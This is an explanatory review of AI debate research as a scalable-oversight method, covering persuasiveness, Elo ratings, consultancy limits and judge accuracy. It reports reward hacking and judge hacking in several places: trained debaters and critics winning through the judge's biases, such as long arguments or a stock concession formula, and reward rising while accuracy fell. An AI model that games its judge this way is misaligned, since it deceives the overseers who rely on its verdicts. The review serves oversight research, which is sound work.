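# Whether training AI debaters to persuade makes judges more or less accurate

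## How debate, persuasiveness and judge accuracy are defined and measured

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI model that knows more than its supervisor. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a side. The debate is zero-sum. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

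Developers now shape language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the outputs they approve of. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. Debate is one proposed method of "scalable oversight", meaning supervision that keeps working as models improve.

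Training models on debate rewards them for winning, which makes them more persuasive. Whether this makes judges more or less accurate is an empirical question. In 2024 experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while a more persuasive model arguing alone made them less accurate or no more accurate. Reinforcement learning runs in 2026 have complicated that result. In its review of earlier work, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports accuracy gains on mathematics but also debaters that learned to exploit the judge, which it treats as an open problem.

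### Debate and consultancy

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a debate about a science-fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The question is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, the correct one, they go prospecting, find no radioactivity and eat lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

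Debater B opened by quoting a genuine passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive, which looks like good evidence on its own. Debater A answered that this lesson happens over dinner, after the hike has ended, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Debater B could only reply that the timing mattered less than Teena's learning throughout the story. The human judge chose A with 85% confidence.

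Debates in that experiment ran for three rounds. In each round, both models wrote arguments of at most 150 words at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. Software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those quotations.

Consultancy uses one model instead of two debaters. This model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. In their version, they assign the consultant's answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. They describe this as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which the judge hears from a single expert and has no reason to assume that the expert is honest.

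A consultant assigned to defend answer B about Teena would quote the isotope lesson and leave out the dinner. If the judge asked whether the lesson really took place on the hike, the consultant could respond with another true quotation about uranium. Khan and colleagues say that a lone consultant could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer. They gave consultants up to 300 words per argument, twice the debaters' allowance, so that judges had the same amount to read in both conditions.

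The example also shows why training for persuasion might help. A debater that expects a capable opponent gains little from a claim the opponent can refute, and a more skilled debater A is more likely to find the line about dinner. But the reward goes to whoever wins, so if length, confidence or repetition moves the judge, training will produce more of it whether or not the answer is true. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this when they trained a single model with no opponent, using a weaker AI judge to reward its answers to mathematics problems. Its reward rose while its answers grew less accurate. Adding a critic to argue against the solutions helped, but an opponent is no safeguard if it can exploit the judge's weaknesses too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic came to win almost every time by writing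 long arguments, which the judge favoured.

### Win rate, Elo rating and judge accuracy

Persuasiveness means how often the judge sides with a model. Measuring it requires no knowledge of the right answers, which is what makes it usable as a training target where nobody has an answer key. Khan and colleagues define it first as a win rate. Take $N$ questions, each with two candidate answers, and let debater $D_1$ defend the first answer and $D_2$ the second. If the judge sides with $D_1$ on $n_1$ of those questions, its win rate is

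$$\omega_1=\frac{n_1}{N}$$

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the researchers run each question again with the sides swapped and average the results to get $\bar\omega_1$. If $\bar\omega_1$ exceeds one half, $D_1$ is more persuasive than $D_2$ to this judge.

A win rate depends on the opponent. To put many debaters on one scale, the researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess, which turns the difference between two ratings into an expected win rate:

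$$\bar\omega_1=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, a lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. Only the differences between ratings affect these predictions, so Khan and colleagues set one model, Claude 2.1, at zero. They then chose the other ratings to minimise the squared error between predicted and observed win rates. Because they knew the correct answers, they could also give each model two ratings, $E^C$ for debates where it argued the correct side and $E^I$ for debates where it argued the incorrect side.

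Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the known right answer. For debate, Khan and colleagues measure it in self-play, where a model argues against a copy of itself. For consultancy, they run each question twice, once with the consultant arguing each side, and average the two accuracies.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compute these quantities slightly differently in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They count a verdict as correct when the judge puts more than 50% probability on the right answer, and they report a debater's win rate as its chance of beating an average debater from their own tournament. The same win rate in two papers can therefore reflect quite different levels of skill.

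Both measures can also mislead. Language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer arguments, and their verdicts can change when the order of the two answers is swapped. Khan and colleagues found that ratings rose with the number of words a debater could use, so they imposed strict word limits. They also had the AI judge read every debate in both orders. Accuracy can mislead because commercial models often concede when they have to defend something false. If debater B concedes, the judge reaches the correct verdict without any test of debate. The researchers therefore advise tuning debaters on Elo rating and only measuring accuracy afterwards.

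### What a more skilled debater does to accuracy in self-play

When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy wins and the other loses on every question, so their win rates average 50% however skilled the model is. Judge accuracy is the share of debates won by the copy arguing for the correct answer, and can range from 0 to 100%. Greater skill changes accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other.

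The two Elo ratings put a number on this. If a model has rating $E^C$ on the correct side and $E^I$ on the incorrect side, the predicted accuracy in self-play is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E^I-E^C)/400}}$$

If the correct side is rated 200 points higher, the judge is right $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or about 76%, of the time. If training adds 150 points to both sides' ratings, the new model will usually beat the old one, but the gap and the judge's accuracy stay the same. If training instead adds 250 points on the correct side and 50 on the incorrect side, the gap doubles to 400 and accuracy rises to 91%. If it adds 50 on the correct side and 250 on the incorrect side, the gap disappears and accuracy falls to 50%. The average rating gain is 150 points in all three cases.

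Experiments can therefore test whether the gap between $E^C$ and $E^I$ widens as the overall rating rises. It plausibly should, because as both debaters get better at searching the story, debater A can find the line about dinner, which is in the text, while debater B can find only more talk of uranium. But the rules of the game don't guarantee this. The formula is also an approximation, since it reduces a model's performance on hundreds of different questions to two numbers. Khan and colleagues measured self-play accuracy directly rather than relying on the formula, and they used different questions from the ones behind the ratings.

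### The limit on consultancy with assigned answers

A consultant has no opponent, so its average win rate need not be one half. This affects the arithmetic when comparing consultancy with debate.

Let $c$ be the share of cases in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is correct, and $m$ the share in which the judge accepts it when it is wrong. The consultant argues each side equally often, so its average win rate is $w=(c+m)/2$. The judge is right on accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, so accuracy is

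$$\alpha=\frac{c+(1-m)}{2}$$

Substituting $m=2w-c$ gives $\alpha=c+\tfrac12-w$. Since $c$ cannot exceed 1,

$$\alpha\le 1.5-w \qquad \text{for } w\ge\tfrac12$$

For example, 100 questions with one consultancy for each side make 200 sessions, and the consultant argues for the correct answer in only 100 of them. If the judge agrees with the consultant in 180 sessions, at least 80 of those agreements must be mistakes.

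| Consultant's average win rate | Sessions won, out of 200 | Fewest possible mistakes | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 75% | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 90% | 180 | 80 | 60% |
| 100% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Part of any fall in consultancy accuracy is therefore arithmetic. Training or selecting a consultant for persuasiveness is meant to raise $w$, and once $w$ is above one half, each further point lowers the judge's maximum possible accuracy by a point. The same identity, $\alpha=c+\tfrac12-w$, holds for debate in self-play, but there $w$ stays at one half, so accuracy equals $c$, the correct side's win rate. This difference in the rules biases the comparison between the two games.

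Arnesen and colleagues point out that in the best-known results, those of Khan and colleagues, the judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. By this arithmetic, the judge's accuracy could not have been above 60%, however informative the consultants were. Khan and colleagues also included the last row of the table, 50% accuracy at a win rate of 100%, as an extra data point when fitting a trend line to their consultancy results, so some of the line's slope comes from the definition.

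A judge who believes a consultant nine times out of ten, when the consultant is wrong half the time, is still gullible, and training on that judge's verdicts would reward falsehoods. The limit on accuracy also doesn't explain every result. When the judge sides with the consultant less than half the time ($w<\tfrac12$), the highest possible accuracy is $\tfrac12+w$, which rises as the judge agrees more often. The judge sided with the consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained 36% of the time before the final training and about 50% after it, so the highest possible accuracy rose from 86% to about 100%. The limit therefore can't explain why their consultancy results showed no gain in accuracy.

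The limit takes this form only because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think this assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. If a share $q$ of the model's answers is correct, as when it chooses which answer to argue for (open consultancy), the limit becomes $1-|w-q|$. A judge could be perfectly accurate if the model is right 90% of the time and wins approval 90% of the time, but must make some mistakes if the model wins approval more often than it is right.

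### Three ways to make a model more persuasive

Experimenters use "optimisation pressure" to mean how hard they select or train a model's arguments to win the judge's approval. They have applied it in three main ways.

Best-of-N selects among a model's arguments without changing the model. For each turn, the model writes N candidate arguments and a scoring model picks the most persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the scorer was usually GPT-4-Turbo, which, like the judge, could not see the story. It read each candidate next to a stock reply from the opponent and estimated how likely it would be to choose the candidate's side. In one example, two arguments for the same answer scored about 99.98% and 95%, and the debate used the first. With N set to 16, debater B would write sixteen candidate arguments per turn that the isotope lesson was part of the hike.

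Preference training changes the model itself. The experimenter collects pairs of arguments written for the same side of the same question, notes which one did better with the judge, and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely. Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, whose standard form maximises the average, over many pairs, of

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

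Here $x$ is the debate so far, $y_w$ the better argument and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model under training gives to an argument, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the starting model. The objective increases as the model shifts probability from worse arguments to better ones. The variant also accounts for the size of the difference in the judge's confidence.

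In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly argues, receives a numerical reward from the judge and changes slightly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues sampled their judge eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes went to the model that wrote the solution, that model received a reward of 0.75 and its critic received 0.25. The judge did not change during training, so any weakness it had remained for the debaters to find.

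Best-of-N selection can only pick arguments the model already writes occasionally. Training can lead the model to arguments it would almost never have produced otherwise. This leaves more room for better evidence, but also for judge hacking, which means winning approval through the judge's errors rather than the merit of the answer. A good result with best-of-N is therefore weaker evidence about trained debaters than it may seem.

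### Hidden-text and visible-problem tasks

The experiments also differ in why the judge needs help. In a hidden-text task, like the question about Teena, the debaters can read a source and the judge sees only the passages they quote. In a visible-problem task, the judge sees the whole problem, such as an algebra exercise, but is less able than the debaters to solve it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cover both types, calling the first extractive and the second closed.

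A judge without the story is close to guessing. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges with no help got 48% of the two-answer questions right and people got 60%, so almost any honest evidence is an improvement. Debaters can select misleading quotations, but the matching software stops them from passing off forged ones. Without it, the researchers concede, a debater on the wrong side could invent a story in which its answer was true. With an algebra problem, the judge has no passage to match against a source. It has to either follow the reasoning, which it does less well than the debaters, or ignore them and work out the answer alone. The fair comparison is then with the judge's unaided score, which may already be high.

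Khan and colleagues chose text hidden from the judge partly because their early 2024 trials with problems the judge could see had failed. In those trials, which used models now several generations old, debate between GPT-4 models did not improve on the weaker Claude 2's unaided performance. Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to visible problems with a different format, proposer-critic debate. One model proposes a solution, and a second model comments on it, and may agree with it, before the judge rules.

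Proposer-critic debate adds another measure, proposer accuracy, which is the share of proposed solutions that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. It can rise while judge accuracy falls if the proposer gets better at mathematics and the critic gets better at fooling the judge. Judge accuracy is also harder to interpret in this format because correct and incorrect solutions are no longer equally common. If 90% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves every solution is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues therefore score their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

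## Human debaters and the first attempt to train models to debate (2023)

The idea that skill helps debate and harms consultancy comes from an experiment that used human debaters and trained no models. Michael and colleagues wanted to test debate with debaters better than the models of 2023, so they used people as stand-ins for future AI systems. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal argument. Participants debated in some sessions and judged in others.

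The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. The researchers kept only hard ones, which most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to skim the story but which readers with unlimited time got right. The judge never saw the story. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, so a round of debate revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop. To discourage both guessing and endless questioning, the researchers ranked judges by the score

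$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round.

They ran the same task with GPT-4 arguing in place of people, and kept human judges throughout.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters |
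| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters |

When humans did the arguing, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04). The judges also needed less evidence in debates, which revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Because some questions had faulty or arguable answers, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

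The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three conditions fell between −1.16 and −1.24, because confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered scores more than correct verdicts raised them. The average judge of a consultancy would have scored higher by staying at 50% and stopping at once.

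### From GPT-4 to people

People were much better debaters than GPT-4. Of the material GPT-4 quoted, 35% was repetition, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much worse at engaging with the other side's arguments. If the table is read as a comparison between weak debaters (GPT-4) and strong ones (people), judge accuracy rises with stronger debaters from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. This comparison led to the hypothesis that later experiments tested.

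The consultancy figures also show why judges were less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4. Judges believed GPT-4 in 74% of the sessions where it argued for the correct answer and only 13% of those where it argued for the wrong one. It lied so clumsily that judges rejected its wrong answers more often than they accepted its correct ones. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If they argued each side equally often, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. Replacing GPT-4 with people therefore raised the success rate of honest consultants by about 14 percentage points and that of dishonest consultants by 27.

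The arithmetic limit on accuracy explains little of this result, though it explains more of some later consultancy results. Human consultants won about 64% of their sessions, and at that win rate judges could have been up to 86% accurate.

The comparison is still weak evidence for a trend. Only the difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, and neither AI condition differed significantly from either human one. The hypothesis depends on the combined change. Accuracy rose six points in debate and fell six points in consultancy, a contrast of 12 points. A rough calculation from the published counts, treating every session as independent, gives that contrast a standard error of about 8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight reversal to a contrast of nearly 30 points.

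GPT-4 and the human debaters also differed in more than skill. GPT-4's developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this training may partly explain its weakness as a dishonest consultant. A model can be good at arguing and still perform badly when assigned to lie, because it was trained not to. Practice may also have affected the results. The researchers began collecting human debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, by which time the participants had much more experience of judging human debates than the other formats. The gap between human debate and human consultancy remained statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.0487), after controlling for which judge took which session, but that control does not remove any effect of practice.

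In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Michael still took the result as a reason to use debate for hard tasks once models argue well enough for debate to matter, while noting that the result covered a single domain. That seems a fair reading of the ten-point gap between the formats. But the two kinds of debater differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot establish what happens as one kind gets steadily more persuasive.

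### Which mistakes more skill would fix

The researchers' second argument for the hypothesis came from reading the sessions that judges got wrong and labelling each mistake with one or more causes. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the debater on the correct side had failed to use important evidence from the story, which a more skilled debater would have found. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would hide it better. The judge could ask for evidence on the other side, but participants pointed out in feedback sessions that a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained none.

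Other causes of error would not clearly become rarer with more skilled debaters. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond. Requiring one more round would fix this regardless of the debaters' ability. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition of the judge's, which a better dishonest debater would presumably do more often.

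These percentages are based on about 25 mistakes in each format, so the 46% is about 11 debates and the 52% is 13 consultancies. They also don't measure how fast each kind of error would shrink or grow. Michael and colleagues note that dishonest debaters would improve alongside honest ones, and that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have persuaded the judge. The error analysis offers a plausible explanation for the contrast and a good reason to test it with stronger debaters.

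### Why shorter human debates had failed

A year earlier, an overlapping group of researchers had found no benefit from debate on the same kind of question. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Each wrote one short argument with up to three supporting quotations, without seeing the opposing argument. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to search the story.

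On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Those who also saw the quotations chosen by both writers were right 73.3% of the time, and those who saw the quotations and the arguments were right 71.7% of the time, so the quotations helped but the arguments added nothing. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

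One obvious possible explanation for the earlier result was that the debaters couldn't reply to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They paid new writers to rebut the existing arguments, and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations chose correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not significant. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain why the arguments didn't help, since two readers who graded a sample of them gave an average of more than 7 out of 10.

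Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for their better result. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater could never count on a false claim going unanswered. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not see the story, whereas a judge who can skim it for even 90 seconds may learn more from that than from the debaters. All three explanations are reasonable, but the experiment changed all three conditions at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

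The fourth difference is what each experiment compared debate with. The 2022 experiments compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone. The 2023 experiment compared debate with consultancy, and had no condition in which the judge saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Debate could therefore have beaten consultancy in 2023 even if the arguments still added little, because debate guarantees that someone is looking for evidence on the correct side. The amount of evidence can't explain debate's advantage, since consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did.

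### Training Claude 2 to debate

The next step was to train a model to be more persuasive and see whether judges became more accurate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an attempt to do this at Anthropic. The judge again had to answer QuALITY questions without seeing the text, and the debaters and the judge all started from versions of Anthropic's Claude 2.

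Each debater made a single speech and never saw its opponent's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with each other and lost coherence over several rounds. The researchers hoped that a debater would learn to anticipate the likely objections, as a speaker does in an opening statement.

For training, the judge read both speeches and gave a raw score, or logit, to each answer. Writing these as $z_A$ and $z_B$, the two debaters received

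$$r_A=z_A-z_B,\qquad r_B=z_B-z_A$$

If the judge considers only the two answers, $z_A-z_B$ is the logarithm of the odds it gives to A. When the judge is 90% sure of A, debater A's reward is about 2.2 and debater B's is about −2.2. When the judge is 99% sure, the rewards are about 4.6 and −4.6. A debater's reward therefore kept rising as the judge became more certain of its answer, even when the judge already favored that answer. The reward at first included a separate score for general quality, which turned out to be unnecessary.

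When trained against a fixed judge, the debater soon learned a formula for defending wrong answers. It first granted that the other answer might look right at first glance, then said that a closer look favoured its own. The judge favoured this formula regardless of the evidence. Radhakrishnan reported that this early, mild case of judge hacking stopped being a problem once the judge was trained alongside the debater to predict the correct answers, which requires knowing those answers. For questions without known answers, Anthropic planned to train the judge on tasks that had them and then freeze it, so the debater would again face a fixed judge.

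Training made the debaters more persuasive, with their Elo ratings rising over 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selection, with N as high as 16, raised the ratings further, and the two gains added up. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and judged that the trained debaters found better evidence.

On 500 questions held out from training, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after the judge was trained for 50 steps. Both figures average over all the debaters, weak and strong, so the gain did not come from better debating. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned to read debates better, not just how such questions tend to be answered.

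Radhakrishnan tested the hypothesis with a different comparison, holding the judge constant and varying the debaters, and found no strong effect. The judge was about as accurate when copies of a highly rated debater argued against each other as when copies of a weaker one did, which suggests that training had raised ratings on the correct and incorrect sides by similar amounts. When the two debaters differed in strength, accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger one.

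Radhakrishnan attributed the lack of a gain to the models' limited ability and did not consider it much evidence against debate. The format may also be partly responsible, because a debater that never sees its opponent's misleading quotation cannot answer it the way debater A did in the debate about Teena. The judge also left little room for improvement, since it could reach 67% accuracy without any arguments. This may be because Claude 2's training data included some of these texts, a risk that Michael and colleagues had raised for AI judges on this dataset.

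A modest gain would also have been hard to detect. With 500 questions, the standard error on one debater's accuracy is about 2 points, and Arnesen and colleagues later reported a gain of only 4 points from self-play training. Before that, Khan and colleagues found a clear upward trend without training any debaters, by selecting among the arguments of stronger models and letting the debaters reply to each other.

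## Selecting the most persuasive arguments on reading questions (Khan et al., 2024)

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues tested persuasiveness on the same kind of reading question that Anthropic had used, but they selected among arguments from existing models instead of training the models.

### The questions, the debaters and the tournament

The questions again came from QuALITY and concerned science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time, but fewer than half of the readers with a time limit, had answered correctly. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

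As in the debate about Teena, the judge saw three rounds of short arguments but not the story. With separate instructions for each round, the debaters made an opening case in the first, attacked the opponent's argument in the second, and answered the opponent's attack in the third. Before each argument, the model planned in a scratchpad hidden from the opponent and the judge. Under its first instructions, the AI judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. The marks on verified quotations affected its verdicts only after the researchers explained the difference.

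Khan et al. used best-of-N, with N as high as 32, and critique-and-refinement to make debaters more persuasive. In critique-and-refinement, a critic model that can read the story writes several critiques of a draft argument, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. Best-of-N produced the more persuasive debaters, and adding critiques to it did not beat best-of-N alone when both methods called the debater equally often.

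Combining these methods with four models gave 20 debaters. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The debaters met in a Swiss tournament of four rounds and 40 matches, which paired debaters with similar records so that not everyone had to face everyone else. In each match, two debaters argued both sides of 291 questions.

GPT-4-Turbo judged the tournament and also scored the candidate arguments for best-of-N, so the arguments were selected to suit their judge. A debater could have raised its rating by exploiting quirks of GPT-4-Turbo. To check for this, the researchers gave the same transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had played no part in the selection.

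### Accuracy with best-of-16 debaters

For their main comparison, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as both debater and consultant.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. The AI figures in the table come from only 47 questions, so the 76% has a standard error of about 6 points. Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy is much larger than that, and when the researchers repeated the comparison on 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy with every AI judge they tried. On that larger set, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the story.

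The human results come from 953 judgements by 21 judges on 47 questions. In some sessions the judge could question the models between rounds, and in others the judge read a finished transcript. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they could question the models (p = 0.048) and when they couldn't (p = 0.001). The judges' questions made no difference to their accuracy in debate, which surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge steer the debaters towards whatever is still in doubt. The 60% accuracy for people with no help comes from a later experiment on 24 different questions, so debate's improvement over no help is less certain than its improvement over consultancy.

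The researchers read the 161 mistaken human judgements and found the same two main problems that Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater on the correct side had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The published error rates imply roughly 60 mistaken debates and 100 mistaken consultancies, compared with about 25 of each in the 2023 study.

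### Accuracy rises in debate and falls in consultancy

In the tournament, debaters generally had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each of the 20 debaters argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. As expected from the tournament results, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher overall ratings.

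The rise also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, so GPT-4-Turbo's particular preferences don't fully explain it. But weaker judges separated good debaters from bad ones less sharply. When GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 debated GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, the weaker debater won 18% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 30% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater.

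In consultancy, selection again made the models more persuasive, but consultants arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for correct ones, and judge accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that RLHF had left the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so consultants arguing for wrong answers had more room to improve.

That explanation is incomplete, because the same kinds of model, with the same training, also took part in the debates, where the correct side gained more. Part of the difference comes from how persuasiveness affects accuracy in the two formats. Suppose a judge accepts 94% of a consultant's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones, which makes the judge 62% accurate. If selection improves the arguments for both equally, by about 126 points on the Elo scale, the judge accepts 97% of the correct answers and 83% of the wrong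 ones. Accuracy drops to 57% because acceptance of correct answers had almost no room to rise. Accuracy in consultancy can therefore fall even if selection doesn't make consultants especially good at deception. In debate, an equal improvement on both sides would have left accuracy unchanged, so the rise there does require the correct side to improve more.

### A judge that agreed too often

Arnesen and colleagues point out that the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which limited its accuracy to 60% at most. If the rate was exactly 90%, an accuracy of 54% means the judge accepted 94% of the correct answers and 86% of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. But at that rate of agreement, even a judge that accepted every correct answer would have scored only six points higher.

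People judging the same kind of consultant must have agreed with it much less often than the AI judge did. They were 78% accurate, which is possible only if they sided with the consultant in at most 72% of sessions. The AI judge's very low accuracy therefore reflects the judge as well as the format.

Arnesen and colleagues found further evidence of this. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with their consultants 72% of the time before those consultants were trained to persuade it. They retrained their judge for this reason.

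Two side results from Khan and colleagues are also consistent with an AI judge that tends to agree with consultants. When the judge questioned consultants for up to six rounds, accuracy rose as the rounds went on. Consultants on both sides became less persuasive, as one would expect if the questions made the judge less ready to agree. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the same AI judge raised accuracy by about 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes random errors but leaves consistent ones in place, so it doesn't help a judge that consistently agrees.

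A less agreeable judge would probably have shown a smaller fall in accuracy with consultancy. Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, which suggests that consultancy would still be at some disadvantage, but the steepness of the fall is weak evidence about consultancy in general.

### Better models or more persuasive arguments

The debate trend has a different weakness, because the 20 debaters it compares differ in which model they use as well as in how strongly the researchers selected their arguments for persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues say that the choice of model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else. A stronger model reads a long story better, finds better evidence and wins more debates. Judges' accuracy would therefore rise across models even if selecting for persuasiveness within one model did not make judges more accurate.

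Individual tournament matches show how much selection changed each model. The win rates below come from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, and the rating gaps follow from the Elo formula.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Win rate | Implied gap in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no selection | 77.4% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | Claude 2.1, no selection | 59.9% | 70 |
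| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 | 53.4% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-8 | 50.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no selection | Claude 2.1, no selection | 58.2% | 57 |

Selection made a large difference to the weakest model and a small one to the strongest. The top three debaters in the tournament were GPT-4-Turbo with N set to 8, 16 and 32, and they were practically tied. The researchers saw no gain in skill beyond N = 16 and suspected that they had made the sampling too random for N = 32. Their GPT-4-level debaters differed too little in persuasiveness to measure a trend well. Arnesen and colleagues call the relationship between persuasiveness and judge accuracy ambiguous for debaters at this level, and it may have levelled off.

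There is some evidence that selection improved judge accuracy when the underlying model stayed the same. On average, best-of-N and critique-and-refinement each increased the number of verified quotations in every model the researchers analysed. Stronger debaters also used longer genuine quotations and invented fewer. If the selected arguments contained more real evidence, the judge probably benefited. Among only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rose with win rate, but this comparison again mixes two models.

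In another test, the researchers used GPT-4-Base instead of GPT-4-Turbo to score candidate arguments, but kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Accuracy in self-play fell, and its correlation with debater skill weakened. The researchers attribute this to the two models' different preferences, and recommend matching the scorer to the judge.

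If that is right, part of the benefit depends on having the judge's own model choose the arguments, which would be inconvenient when the final judge is a person. But GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured the answer in a particular position, so it may just have been bad at choosing. The researchers also reused the debaters' old ratings instead of running a new tournament, so some debaters may have been less persuasive in this test than their ratings indicated.

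### Persuasiveness in the human study

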